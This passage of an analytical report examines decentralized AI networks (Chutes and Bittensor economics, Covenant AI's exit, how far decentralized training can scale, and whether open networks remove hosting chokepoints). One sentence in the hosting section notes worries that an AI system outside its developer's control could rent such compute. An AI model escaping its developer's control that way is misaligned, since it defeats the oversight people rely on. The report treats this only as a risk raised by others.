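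Much of this traffic also lost money. Agar (2026), a member of the Chutes team, reports in *From Volume to Value* that the service had been processing about 20 billion tokens a day for a sponsored free program and 10 billion for roughly 11,000 users with a free daily allowance. Another 10 billion went through a private customer's model that cost nine times as much to run as it earned. Some companies used the $20 monthly subscription for up to $6,400 worth of requests. After Chutes ended or restricted these arrangements, it processed 45 percent fewer tokens over six weeks, while revenue fell by a quarter.

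Customers have been paying more since then. The company's figures imply average revenue of about 10 cents per million tokens at the start of February 2026 and 14 cents by mid-March. It had reached 34 cents by July 20, according to Agar (2026), in *Last Week in Chutes*. The rise came partly from dropping unpaid use, so it doesn't mean prices more than tripled.

The research firm Pine Analytics estimated in March that Chutes received new TAO worth $52 million a year, AMBCrypto reports. Pine put Chutes' revenue from outside customers at $1.3 to $2.4 million a year, according to Own Your Mind, which would make the subsidy at least 20 times the revenue. In a presentation covered by TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes' NS*, the Chutes team reported higher revenue of more than $1.3 million in 90 days, or about $5.3 million a year. The subsidy would still be about ten times that amount.

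This comparison overstates what miners received, because the TAO supports the market for Chutes's token rather than going to them. Chutes creates at most 7,200 tokens a day for participants, and FalconX found that no subnet's token had recently stayed above 0.10 TAO for long. The miners' 41 percent was therefore worth no more than about 295 TAO a day. At the TAO price used in Pine's estimate, that is about $30 million a year, still more than five times the revenue the team reported.

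Customers would have to pay much more if miners lost this income. Pine warned that the next halving would force Chutes to raise prices, lose miners or depend even more on subsidies. Miners are affected most by the halving of their subnet's own token, which FalconX expects as early as 2027 for some of the oldest subnets. Rising GPU prices have already reduced what the subsidy can buy. TAO Daily reports that Chutes, at its peak, could obtain an H200 for about $0.77 an hour through miners' rewards, but that such offers have largely disappeared.

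There is less evidence about reliability. Neither of Agar's updates gives figures for downtime or failed requests, and there seem to be no independent measurements of outages. The volume suggests the service worked well enough for many customers, but a free or heavily subsidized service can attract users even if it fails fairly often.

### Covenant AI's departure

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, where it ran three of the most valuable subnets. Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of still controlling the network while claiming he no longer ran it. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) lists four allegations. Steeves answered them the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

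| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | What the blockchain could show |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended rewards to Covenant AI's subnets | He can't do that. He sold some of their tokens, which affects rewards as any sale does | The subnets' rewards over time, and any administrator command that changed them |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its community channels | Dare closed the channels himself. Steeves only stopped him temporarily from deleting criticism | Nothing, because the channels were on Discord |
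| He withdrew support for its subnet infrastructure without agreement | He was "not even sure" what this meant | Changes to the subnets' settings, but not to outside servers or software |
| He put pressure on the company with large, visible token sales | He sold less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The time and size of sales from accounts known to be his, but not his motive |

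Dare and Steeves could both be partly right about the rewards. Under the rule in force at the time, selling a subnet's tokens reduced its share of new TAO, so Steeves could have lowered Covenant AI's rewards without any special power. That rule averaged investment over about three months, so a sale would normally have reduced rewards gradually. A sudden stop in rewards right after an administrator command would support Dare's version, but The Block's reports cite no records of one.

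In July, Taostats described a switch that cuts off new TAO to a chosen subnet regardless of the price of the subnet's token. This shows that the software can do what Dare alleged, but not that the switch existed in April or that anyone used it against Covenant AI.

Steeves also said he sold because the three subnets were not running and were withholding nearly all their miners' pay. Anyone could check the claim about withheld pay on the blockchain. He did not respond to the broader accusation that he controlled the network's governance. FalconX considers many of the allegations "dispelled" by his answers, but he is a party to the dispute, and a co-author of the FalconX report declares a financial interest in the Bittensor ecosystem.

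Covenant AI itself hurt investors by selling all its subnet tokens, whose prices fell by as much as 40 percent almost instantly. TAO dropped from $338 to $285 within two hours. Other subnet owners publicly declared their loyalty to Bittensor, as TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes.

The company's main subnet continued under new management. Steeves rebuilt it within four days as Teutonic and announced plans for a trillion-parameter model, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. The subnet has since released a 10-billion-parameter model. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, each miner tries to improve the current best version of the model, and a new version replaces it only if it predicts text measurably better. Miners therefore compete to train the same model, whereas Covenant-72B's participants combined their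 updates in every round.

### Taking over a subnet

Steeves responded to the departure by proposing that owners lock up tokens to keep their subnets. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes the version that took effect in July. Token holders who lock their tokens build up "conviction", which reaches 63 percent of the locked amount after about 43 days and 86 percent after twice as long. Once a subnet is a year old, a holder with enough conviction can take it over, along with the owner's share of the rewards. Since August, a challenger has needed conviction equal to 18 percent of the eligible tokens, according to Bittensor.

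The owner's locked tokens count in full immediately, which gives owners an advantage over challengers. An owner who wants to keep control now has a reason to stay invested, and investors can see when the owner's tokens are becoming available for sale. But the rule can't stop a team from leaving, and it allows a wealthy outsider to take over a subnet someone else built.

### Who can change or stop the blockchain

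Bittensor's own documentation partly supports Dare's broader complaint. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind the network, control administrator access. The keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, can replace the blockchain's software and change its rules. Token holders can't vote on these decisions, because the developers removed the earlier voting system. The documentation does not name the keyholders, so it neither confirms nor rules out Dare's claim that Steeves effectively controls them.

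The foundation has also shown that it can stop the entire chain. On July 2, 2024, an attacker began emptying users' wallets and stole about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. The attacker had collected users' private keys through a fake version of Bittensor's software, uploaded to a public download site in May, and not through a failure of the blockchain itself.

The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's account of its response. The foundation noticed the unusual transfers after 20 minutes. Fifteen minutes later, it put the machines that add blocks to the chain behind a firewall, in what it called "safe mode". No other computers could connect, and all transactions stopped. The chain was still halted about 35 hours after the last transaction.

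The shutdown probably protected users from further theft, but a network that nobody controlled could not have shut down so quickly. Bittensor's foundation still had this power in April 2026, when a preview of the project's documentation listed operation of the blockchain among the forms of control that the foundation had yet to transfer.

Bittensor's developers have designed a system to share control. Only about 20 selected community members could submit proposals, and two of the Triumvirate's three members would still have to approve each one. Up to 32 leading subnet owners and validators would then review it, and it would take effect automatically unless at least 51 percent of them voted against it.

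Steeves promised in May 2026 that on-chain governance would arrive that summer, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. In August, Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) still described it as undeployed. The network's list of upgrades, which covers releases through October and several planned ones, does not include on-chain governance.

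## How large decentralized training can grow

Covenant-72B used more compute than any other model known to have come from an open network, but only about a thousandth as much as the largest company run known in 2025. Supporters of decentralized training believe that such networks could eventually reach the frontier, meaning the scale of the leading companies' biggest runs. Their argument depends on four premises:

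1. Better methods can make ordinary internet connections fast enough for the largest models.
2. Enough suitable hardware sits idle outside the leading companies.
3. A network can persuade the owners of that hardware to contribute it.
4. The finished model is worth the cost, including whatever training over the internet adds.

Long made a similar argument in 2024 and went further, predicting that networks could gather far more computing power than any company and might therefore train the best models. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that networks are unlikely to gather enough hardware for it this decade.

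### The main runs compared by compute

Most of the compute figures below assume six operations per parameter per token. The figure for Pluralis-8B comes from Pluralis. The figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known in 2025, is calculated from Epoch AI's statement that a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 100 times larger.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
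| Grok 4 (2025) | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as much |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 16,000 times |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times |

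Parameter counts alone can be misleading. Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest distributed pre-training run over the open internet, but Covenant-72B used about 700 times as much compute. In May 2026, Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* that Jon Durbin of Chutes had demonstrated decentralized training of a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes. Even at the speed of Covenant-72B's nodes, those four would have needed about eight years to train the model on 20 tokens per parameter.

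Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up around mid-2031.

However, early growth was easy because it started from almost nothing. A 600,000th of the largest runs is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in under an hour. A few willing participants with good servers can supply a hundred GPUs, but growing from there to a hundred thousand requires participation on an industrial scale.

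Growth also seems to have slowed sharply in 2026. A run with twenty times the compute of Consilience 40B would have used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Covenant-72B used less than a tenth of that, and no larger decentralized run appears to have finished since July.

The largest training run is probably now bigger than Grok 4's. If the largest run grows fivefold from the end of 2025, it will reach about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. That is plausible, since Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform about that much computation in 100 days at the speed Epoch AI estimates. The gap would then be about 5,000-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

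### The trillion-parameter run announced for subnet 3

Bittensor was supposed to host a much larger training run in 2026. After Covenant AI left in April, Steeves promised on Discord that subnet 3 would train a billion-parameter model in a week and a 30-billion-parameter model in a month. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes the message, which ends with "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* gave mid-to-late May as the date for the trillion-parameter run and roughly four weeks as its duration.

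This was never realistic with the computing power the subnet had shown. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B's network averaged about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so it would have needed about 60 years. Finishing in four weeks would have required 800 times its speed. Even a mixture-of-experts model that used a fifteenth of its weights for each token would have taken about four years.

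The run doesn't appear to have taken place. Instead, the subnet held a competition from June 2 to August 10 to improve a much smaller model, Teutonic-I. According to Dendrite Holdings, it has 8.6 billion parameters, although the subnet markets it as a 10-billion-parameter model. Miners' versions competed against the current best model 2,163 times and replaced it 203 times.

Dendrite Holdings reports an average score of 62.3 percent for Teutonic-I on 11 tests, compared with 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many parameters. The higher score could be because Teutonic-I's training data was better or because it included test questions. The developers have not named their 12 datasets or documented any check for test questions in them.

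They also do not report how much compute the miners used. The sequence of winning models would have had to process about 9 trillion tokens in 70 days to exceed Covenant-72B's total compute. Miners also trained many losing versions, which did not contribute to the final model.

The next model, Teutonic-II, has 110 billion parameters and uses about 7.3 billion for each token. In August it was still untrained, with random weights, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*. The subnet seems to be following Steeves's original plan to grow from 1 billion to 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, but far more slowly than promised.

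### Bandwidth leaves room for much larger runs

INTELLECT-1 used fairly simple methods to reduce its traffic, and Epoch AI calculated that better ones would allow larger models to be trained over the same connections. Rounding updates to 4 bits instead of 8 and sending only a quarter of the values would make each message eight times smaller, so the model could be eight times larger. Training compute usually grows with the square of model size, so it would increase 64-fold. Exchanging updates while training continues would allow the model to double in size once more, increasing compute another fourfold.

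Together, these changes would allow 64 × 4 = 256 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3 percent of Grok 4's total. Covenant-72B's nodes sent far less than a quarter of their values, so the data could be compressed further, but nobody has tested such heavy compression on a frontier-scale run. Epoch AI expects some of the methods to fail at larger scales or in combination.

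Memory is another limit when every participant holds the whole model. At 16 bytes per weight, training a trillion-parameter model takes 16 terabytes, more than 11 times what a Covenant-72B node has. Cruz therefore argues that only splitting the model among participants can make frontier training widely accessible.

Mixture-of-experts models make data parallelism even harder, because nodes have to exchange updates for all the weights but use only a small fraction of them for each token. If a node used Covenant-72B's method to train Open Athena's Marin model, it would send about seven times as much data per exchange as a node training Covenant-72B, but do only a third as much arithmetic per token. Bandwidth probably doesn't rule out runs many times larger than Covenant-72B, but it could limit the kinds of model a network can train efficiently.

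### Plenty of hardware exists, but little of it is available

Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. The largest data centers had the equivalent of about 300,000 each, less than 2 percent of the total. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 190,000 H100s for 100 days, assuming they ran at 30 percent of their maximum speed.

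Most of these chips belong to companies that bought them to use or rent out, so even a share that looks small could be hard to obtain. Epoch AI suggests that many could be idle for long periods but doesn't measure how many. The GPU shortage of early 2026 suggests that few good chips were unused at the time.

Gaming PCs and laptops are more likely to be idle. Long argues they are closer to data-center hardware than people think. Apple's M3 Max laptop chip supports 128 gigabytes of memory, more than an H100's 80, and draws a seventh of the power. The H100's memory is eight times as fast by the essay's own figures, though Long calls the difference marginal. Long's case is stronger on memory size. One layer of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits, or 16 gigabytes with everything training requires, so a good gaming card can hold it.

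### What Folding@home and Bitcoin suggest

Epoch AI used two existing networks to estimate how much hardware people might contribute. Folding@home, which relied on volunteers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Keeping that up for 100 days would give

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 40 times Covenant-72B's total and similar to what companies used for GPT-4 and Llama 3. The figure is optimistic because the peak was brief. Long puts the peak at only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which would halve the total. If Long's figure is the hardware's rated speed and training achieved 30 percent of it, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only six times Covenant-72B's. Folding@home's volunteers also worked on separate tasks and never had to wait for each other.

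Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them. A mining company estimated that equipment and infrastructure cost $30 million per exahash per second, a unit of mining speed. Bitcoin was running at about 943 exahashes per second, so Epoch AI valued the whole network's equipment at roughly $30 billion. The same sum would pay for an AI data center using about a gigawatt of power, which could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

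Bitcoin's machines couldn't be used for this because mining doesn't involve the decimal arithmetic that AI needs, so the comparison only shows how much money a network can attract. Long instead compares power consumption and gets a far more favorable result. In 2022, Bitcoin drew about 17 gigawatts on average, roughly 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. But a gigawatt of mining equipment costs about $2 billion, while a gigawatt of AI servers and buildings costs about $24 billion by Epoch AI's estimates. Comparing power therefore overstates what the same investors could build for AI by about twelvefold.

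From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that the largest training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. This range depends heavily on the networks' current size. Epoch AI also estimated that Covenant AI's network was running at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would leave room for only about 3- to 400-fold growth. But the average speed calculated from the finished run was about a fifteenth of that, so the higher figure is probably the GPUs' theoretical maximum, and the original range is reasonable. At the average speed, the network was about 5,000 times slower than the Fairwater site in Atlanta, not 300 times as Epoch AI estimated.

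Paying for this growth would be difficult. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour per node, the accepted work in Covenant-72B cost about $1.8 million in GPU time. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.9 billion at the same rate. In July 2026, Bittensor was issuing new TAO worth about $250 million a year across all its subnets, so paying for one such run would take all of its new TAO for more than seven years.

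Evidence is mixed on whether hardware owners want to take part. Covenant-72B attracted fewer nodes than planned, although it paid them. Pluralis-8B accepted single gaming cards and had more applicants than it could admit. Lowering the hardware requirement seems to attract more people, but each contributes much less.

### Why money usually goes further in a data center

Anyone who can pay for thousands of GPUs can usually get more training out of them in one place. Cruz recalls a leading researcher comparing decentralized pre-training to "fighting gravity" at an event in October 2025. The objection can be written as a condition. Decentralized training is cheaper only if

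price per GPU-hour, relative to a data center < e / c,

where e is how fast the GPUs train compared with those in a data center and c is how many times as much compute they need for an equally good model.

Agora reached 63 percent of a data center's efficiency, so even if its models learn equally well, its GPUs have to be at least 37 percent cheaper to match the data center's cost. Orion-100B ran at about 53 percent of data-center speed including its pauses, so its GPUs have to be about 47 percent cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a DiLoCo network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute, so its GPUs would have to be at least 83 percent cheaper, even if no time were lost to communication.

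Cruz believes discounts this large are available, noting that cloud companies sell interruptible GPUs at up to 90 percent off. Macrocosmos plans to use these GPUs next, then strangers' machines, and then home computers, but Orion-100B tested none of them. A large run could also drive up the price of the GPUs it rents, as Pearl's miners did on Vast.ai.

Otherwise idle hardware is the best answer to the objection, because its owner has already paid for it. An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, which costs about 7 cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting one on Akash costs about 35 cents an hour. An owner who charges only for electricity therefore offers an 80 percent discount, which is enough for a system as efficient as Agora. But an owner who could rent the card to someone else would give up 28 cents an hour, so this works mainly with volunteers and with machines that nobody else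 wants to rent.

Long adds that scattered machines don't need a data center's cooling, which Long puts at about 40 percent of its operating costs, and can use small sources of cheap power such as landfill gas. Long also argues that price matters less than the quality of the model a network can produce, since customers will choose the best one. This argument favors networks only if they can gather more hardware than companies, and until they do, it implies that customers will choose the companies' models. Long expects networks to earn money in the meantime from specialized models, such as ones for voice cloning or particular kinds of images.

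### Scarce power favors spreading out, but not necessarily open networks

Large data centers are running into limits on electricity. According to Epoch AI, US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. The grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centers agreed to cut their power use for 22 hours a year, but this capacity is spread over many places.

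Companies can train a model across many sites without relying on an open network of strangers. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt network of 23 sites, the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers. Synchronization would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Scarce power is therefore a good reason to train in many places, but the case for an open network is clear only when the power sources are very small or isolated.

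Research on low-communication training also helps companies. Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of it, and Epoch AI notes that the techniques can help companies use older hardware and cope with failures.

### Shared ownership and reinforcement learning

Shared ownership could attract people who wouldn't contribute for hourly pay, and Avraham and colleagues expect this to make open participation economically sustainable. But people invest when they expect a network to have customers, and no training network has yet shown that a model it trained can earn enough to pay for training the next one. Chutes has paying customers, but they pay to use models that other developers trained.

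Reinforcement learning is a stronger reason for optimism because it is easier to spread over slow connections. According to Epoch AI, training on an attempt takes about twice as many operations as generating it, but generation takes more GPU time because it is limited by memory speed. At INTELLECT-2's four-to-one ratio of generation to training, a developer with one cluster could direct a run five times the size of one the cluster could handle alone.

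Prime Intellect, however, used a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, its larger follow-up run. This suggests that one cluster was the better choice when the company had access to enough GPUs, though it doesn't prove that the decentralized method had reached its limit.

### What growth over the next two years would show

The estimates below take Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as the largest decentralized training run as of December 2026. They assume that the largest frontier run uses 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at that point and that this figure continues to grow fivefold a year, to about 6 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2028.

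| Yearly growth of decentralized runs | Largest decentralized run, end of 2028 | Frontier run is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 130,000 times |
| 5-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 5,200 times |
| 20-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 330 times |
| 360-fold | 6 × 10²⁸ | No gap |

Growth below fivefold a year would support the skeptics, because networks would be falling further behind the frontier. At fivefold, they would reach roughly Folding@home's scale by the end of 2028 but get no closer to the frontier. Sustained growth of 20-fold a year would support the optimists, though networks still wouldn't catch up until about 2033. A training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2027 would be an early sign that they had returned to that rate. At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, that run would take less than $40 million in GPU time, and one 20 times larger would cost over $700 million.

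Faster growth would exhaust the available money and hardware sooner. Epoch AI saw room for runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute, so it suggested that the current pace could last three to six years. At the current 20-fold a year, however, compute would grow 50-fold in only 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Three to six years fits fourfold annual growth, which is how fast the gap with frontier runs would shrink, so Epoch AI may have used that rate by mistake. Even a network with as much investment as Bitcoin could supply only about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around a twentieth of the compute projected for a frontier run at the end of 2028.

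## Whether these networks remove hosting chokepoints

Advocates of decentralized AI often argue that it leaves nobody able to deny a model hosting. They see this as protection for people whom a company or government might otherwise cut off. Others consider it dangerous because an AI system outside its developer's control could rent the same computing capacity.

The argument has four premises:

1. The model's weights are available to the people who want to run it.
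2. No single host is needed, because many separately owned machines could run the model.
3. Nothing else that the network needs depends on a single party.
4. The network is good enough for people to use.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

Advocates' favorite example dates from June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company. Anthropic would need a license before giving any foreign national access to the models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

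Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company called the order a "misunderstanding". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

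Jones (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, calls these events "the entire argument for decentralized AI" and reports that a crypto token built on that idea rose about 30 percent within twelve hours of the news. The shutdown shows how quickly a government can cut off a model that only one company hosts. But no decentralized network could have kept Fable 5 or Mythos 5 running, because Anthropic had not published their weights.

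If a model's weights are public, people with copies and the hardware to run them don't need a network. A network makes a difference only to people who can get the weights but don't have the hardware. Even they can usually rent a server from an ordinary cloud company or pay one of the many services that run open-weight models. For these models, a decentralized network should therefore be compared with the whole market of ordinary hosts. The network matters most if all those hosts refuse to run a model, for example because a law requires them to.

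Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law, because it targeted the mere use of a model. A network company that sells access to other people's GPUs could receive a similar order. If it didn't know its customers' nationalities, it might have to switch a model off for everyone, as Anthropic did.

### How many hosts have to be willing

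The number of willing hosts a model needs depends on how the network runs it. A marketplace customer needs one willing owner with a large enough machine, while a Petals swarm needs enough willing owners to host every layer.

Suppose that half of all owners would refuse a particular model, and that each decides independently. If ten owners have machines that can hold the whole model, the chance that at least one is willing is

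1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9 percent.

Now suppose that thirty owners have smaller machines. The model is in ten slices, and three owners hold each slice. The chance that every slice still has a willing owner is only

(1 − 0.5³)¹⁰ = 26 percent.

Petals can do much better than this because its servers can switch layers, so any ten willing owners could cover the whole model. The chance of finding at least ten among the thirty is 98 percent. However, they would have to download their new layers, so the swarm would still need a source of weights.

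In practice, owners may not decide independently if their machines are in the same country or hosted by the same company. A national ban would affect everyone in the country at once, and a hosting company could disconnect all the nodes in its data centers.

### Many "peers" are rented servers

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many nodes in decentralized AI networks are in commercial data centers, but the hardware requirements suggest that many are. Covenant-72B's participants needed servers with eight B200 GPUs, and many of the gaming cards in the Pluralis-8B run were probably in servers too. A 2025 copy of Chutes' instructions for miners requires every machine to have its own fixed internet address, which many home connections lack. The instructions also rule out machines rented through Vast.ai or Runpod, a similar service.

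During the Pluralis-8B run, a large group of contributors left at once. Avraham and colleagues don't know why, but they mention an outage at a computing provider as a possible cause. If so, nodes that looked independent relied on the same company.

Researchers have measured older peer-to-peer networks more carefully than those built for AI. IPFS is a file-sharing network designed to work without a central server. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (2023) found that 79.6 percent of IPFS nodes were in data centers and that three companies hosted 51.9 percent. When the researchers instead counted every internet address they had seen, the data-center share fell to 39.9 percent. Home connections change addresses often, so this method counts the same home computer several times and can make a network seem much less dependent on data centers than it is.

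Ethereum's nodes are also concentrated. In 2022, three cloud companies hosted more than 70 percent of its main network's nodes, according to figures in CryptoSlate's *Data center operator hosting 17% of Ethereum's nodes*. One of them, the German company Hetzner, announced that its terms prohibited staking on its servers. A host may therefore object to an entire kind of use, whatever the individual customer has done. But The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* still lists Hetzner among the three main hosts, so the company probably didn't enforce the rule strictly or later dropped it.

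A few hosts can disrupt a network without hosting most of its nodes. Ethereum, for example, stops finalizing transactions if a third of its validators go offline at once. Location also matters, because governments act within national borders. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) found that the United States and Germany together accounted for more than half of the active addresses in the cryptocurrency networks it studied. It also found that Filecoin, a file-storage network, relied relatively little on large hosts, so heavy use of them is not inevitable.

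*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) provides the closest comparison involving AI. It found 152,137 internet addresses where people had left Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, open to outsiders. About 43 percent of these addresses had a registered name that could help identify the host, and 53 percent of those had names used by large clouds or companies that rent out virtual servers. That is at least 23 percent of all the addresses, and the true share could be much higher. These servers don't form a network, but they show that people who run their own models often use a hosting company's hardware.

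### The services around the hosts

A network with plenty of willing hosts still needs other services, and their providers can refuse too. A refusal matters less if someone else could take over quickly. Most of the replacement times below are rough estimates, because few of these services have ever had to be replaced.

Petals and Agora keep their lists of nodes in shared directories, so no single machine has to hold the list. A newcomer still needs the address of at least one machine that is already connected. Whoever runs the machines that newcomers usually contact first could shut them down, though there are no known cases of this. Someone else could set up replacements within hours, but participants would have to learn the new addresses.

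Marketplaces and training networks can turn participants away. Two-thirds of the clients that tried to join the Pluralis-8B run never got in. The run was full when 89 percent of the rejected requests arrived. Replacing the operator would be hard in a system like Agora, where nodes verify each other using credentials that only the operator can sign. Every node would have to accept a new signer, which would in practice mean starting a new network.

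Validators can exclude people by rejecting their work. In an average round of Covenant-72B's training, validators left out almost a third of the nodes that submitted work, because their work had failed checks or scored too low for one of the 20 places. Another validator could start running the same software within days, but its scores would matter only if the other participants or the payment system accepted them.

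A file storage company can close an account, but many others sell a similar service. Moving the files and changing the software's settings should take days at most.

**Weights and software.** Websites that distribute models can remove them. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, could remove Covenant-72B's weights, for example. But if many people already have copies, they can upload them elsewhere within hours. The people who maintain a network's software are harder to replace. Development of Petals stopped in 2024, and nobody seems to have taken over. The developers abandoned the project rather than refusing to serve anyone, but users are still left with software that doesn't support newer models.

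**Payment and token exchange.** Card companies can refuse to process payments, and exchanges can refuse to trade a token. Customers can often switch to another payment method within a day, but miners who can't sell their tokens have a bigger problem because they need ordinary money for electricity and hardware. The blockchain can also stop, as Bittensor's did for more than a day in 2024 when its foundation halted all transactions.

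Whoever runs the website or API (the service through which customers' programs send requests to a model) can block a customer or remove a model. Building another takes days or weeks, and customers have to move to it.

An internet provider can disconnect a node, but the network can usually send work to another node within minutes. Disconnecting a company's central servers is much more serious.

GPU owners can withdraw their machines from a network or ask for more than it can pay. Chutes, for example, lost access to most of its cheapest H200 GPUs as the market tightened. Replacing thousands of GPUs during a shortage could take months, even though finding one may take minutes.

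The next table shows who provided each service in five cases. The columns for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B cover only the training runs.

| Function | Akash lease | Petals swarm | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Chutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer discovery | Akash blockchain | Shared directory and a health monitor | Bittensor | Shared directory, with entry through Pluralis | Chutes |
| Admission | Each provider | Open to anyone | Open to anyone with the hardware | Pluralis | Open registration, then checks by Chutes |
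| Scoring | Not needed | None | A validator | None, but Pluralis monitored nodes | Chutes |
| File storage | The provider's disk | Volunteers' disks | Cloudflare | Cloud storage | Miners' disks |
| Weights and software | The customer chooses both | Published weights, unmaintained software | Covenant AI | Pluralis | Published weights, Chutes' software |
| Payment | Blockchain, or card through the web console | None | Bittensor | None described | Chutes charges customers, Bittensor pays miners |
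| Website or API | Optional web console | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Chutes |
| Internet access | The provider's | Each volunteer's | Each participant's | Each participant's and Pluralis's | Each miner's and Chutes' |
| GPU supply | Independent providers | Volunteers | Owners of large servers | Pluralis and outsiders | Miners |
| Hardest to replace | A provider with the right GPU | Enough volunteers for every layer | The validator | Pluralis | Chutes |

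### Covenant-72B relied on Cloudflare and a validator

Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, R2, rather than directly. Each participant uploaded its updates to its own account and shared the details that others needed to read them. According to Lidin and colleagues, this also let the validator examine updates without having to record them on the blockchain. Cloudflare could have closed any or all of these accounts, though there is no sign that it considered doing so.

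The run would probably have survived, because every node held the whole model and training could have paused while participants opened accounts with another storage company. The main difficulty might have been cost, since many storage companies charge for downloads. In an average round, 24.4 nodes each downloaded 16.9 updates of about 2 gigabytes, for a total of roughly 5 petabytes over 6,190 rounds.

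The validator had more power over the training because it selected which updates counted. Whoever ran it could have excluded a participant by ignoring that participant's updates, or stopped all progress by selecting none. The participants could have continued with another validator, but they would have had to agree on one and find a way to keep getting paid.

After Covenant AI left Bittensor in 2026, the network's co-founder restarted its main subnet within four days. But he used it to train a different model, so this doesn't show that someone else could have resumed an unfinished run as quickly.

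Anyone can download the published weights and run them on a rented machine, so neither Cloudflare nor the validator can stop people from using the finished model.

### Outsiders could not have finished Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B depended much more heavily on one party. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

Only Pluralis ran the first six and last six of the model's 32 layers. If it had withdrawn, the outsiders would have held at most the middle 20 layers. They could not have continued training or used the model without getting the other 12 from Pluralis.

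Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging that kept the copies of each layer similar. Contributors sent in their weights and received the averages back. Avraham and colleagues chose this arrangement because a contributor's machine could have disappeared while responsible for part of the average, and every other machine would then have had to keep its own values for that part.

The system could cope with losing some Pluralis machines. In one test, Avraham and colleagues shut down four machines in one stage during averaging, and later rounds worked normally. But this was a test of breakdown, so it doesn't show what would happen if Pluralis deliberately withdrew all its machines.

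Pluralis also controlled admission. It ran the Authorizer, which issued the credentials nodes needed, and it could change the entry requirements during training. New nodes got their starting weights from cloud storage, where Pluralis saved a copy every 500 updates.

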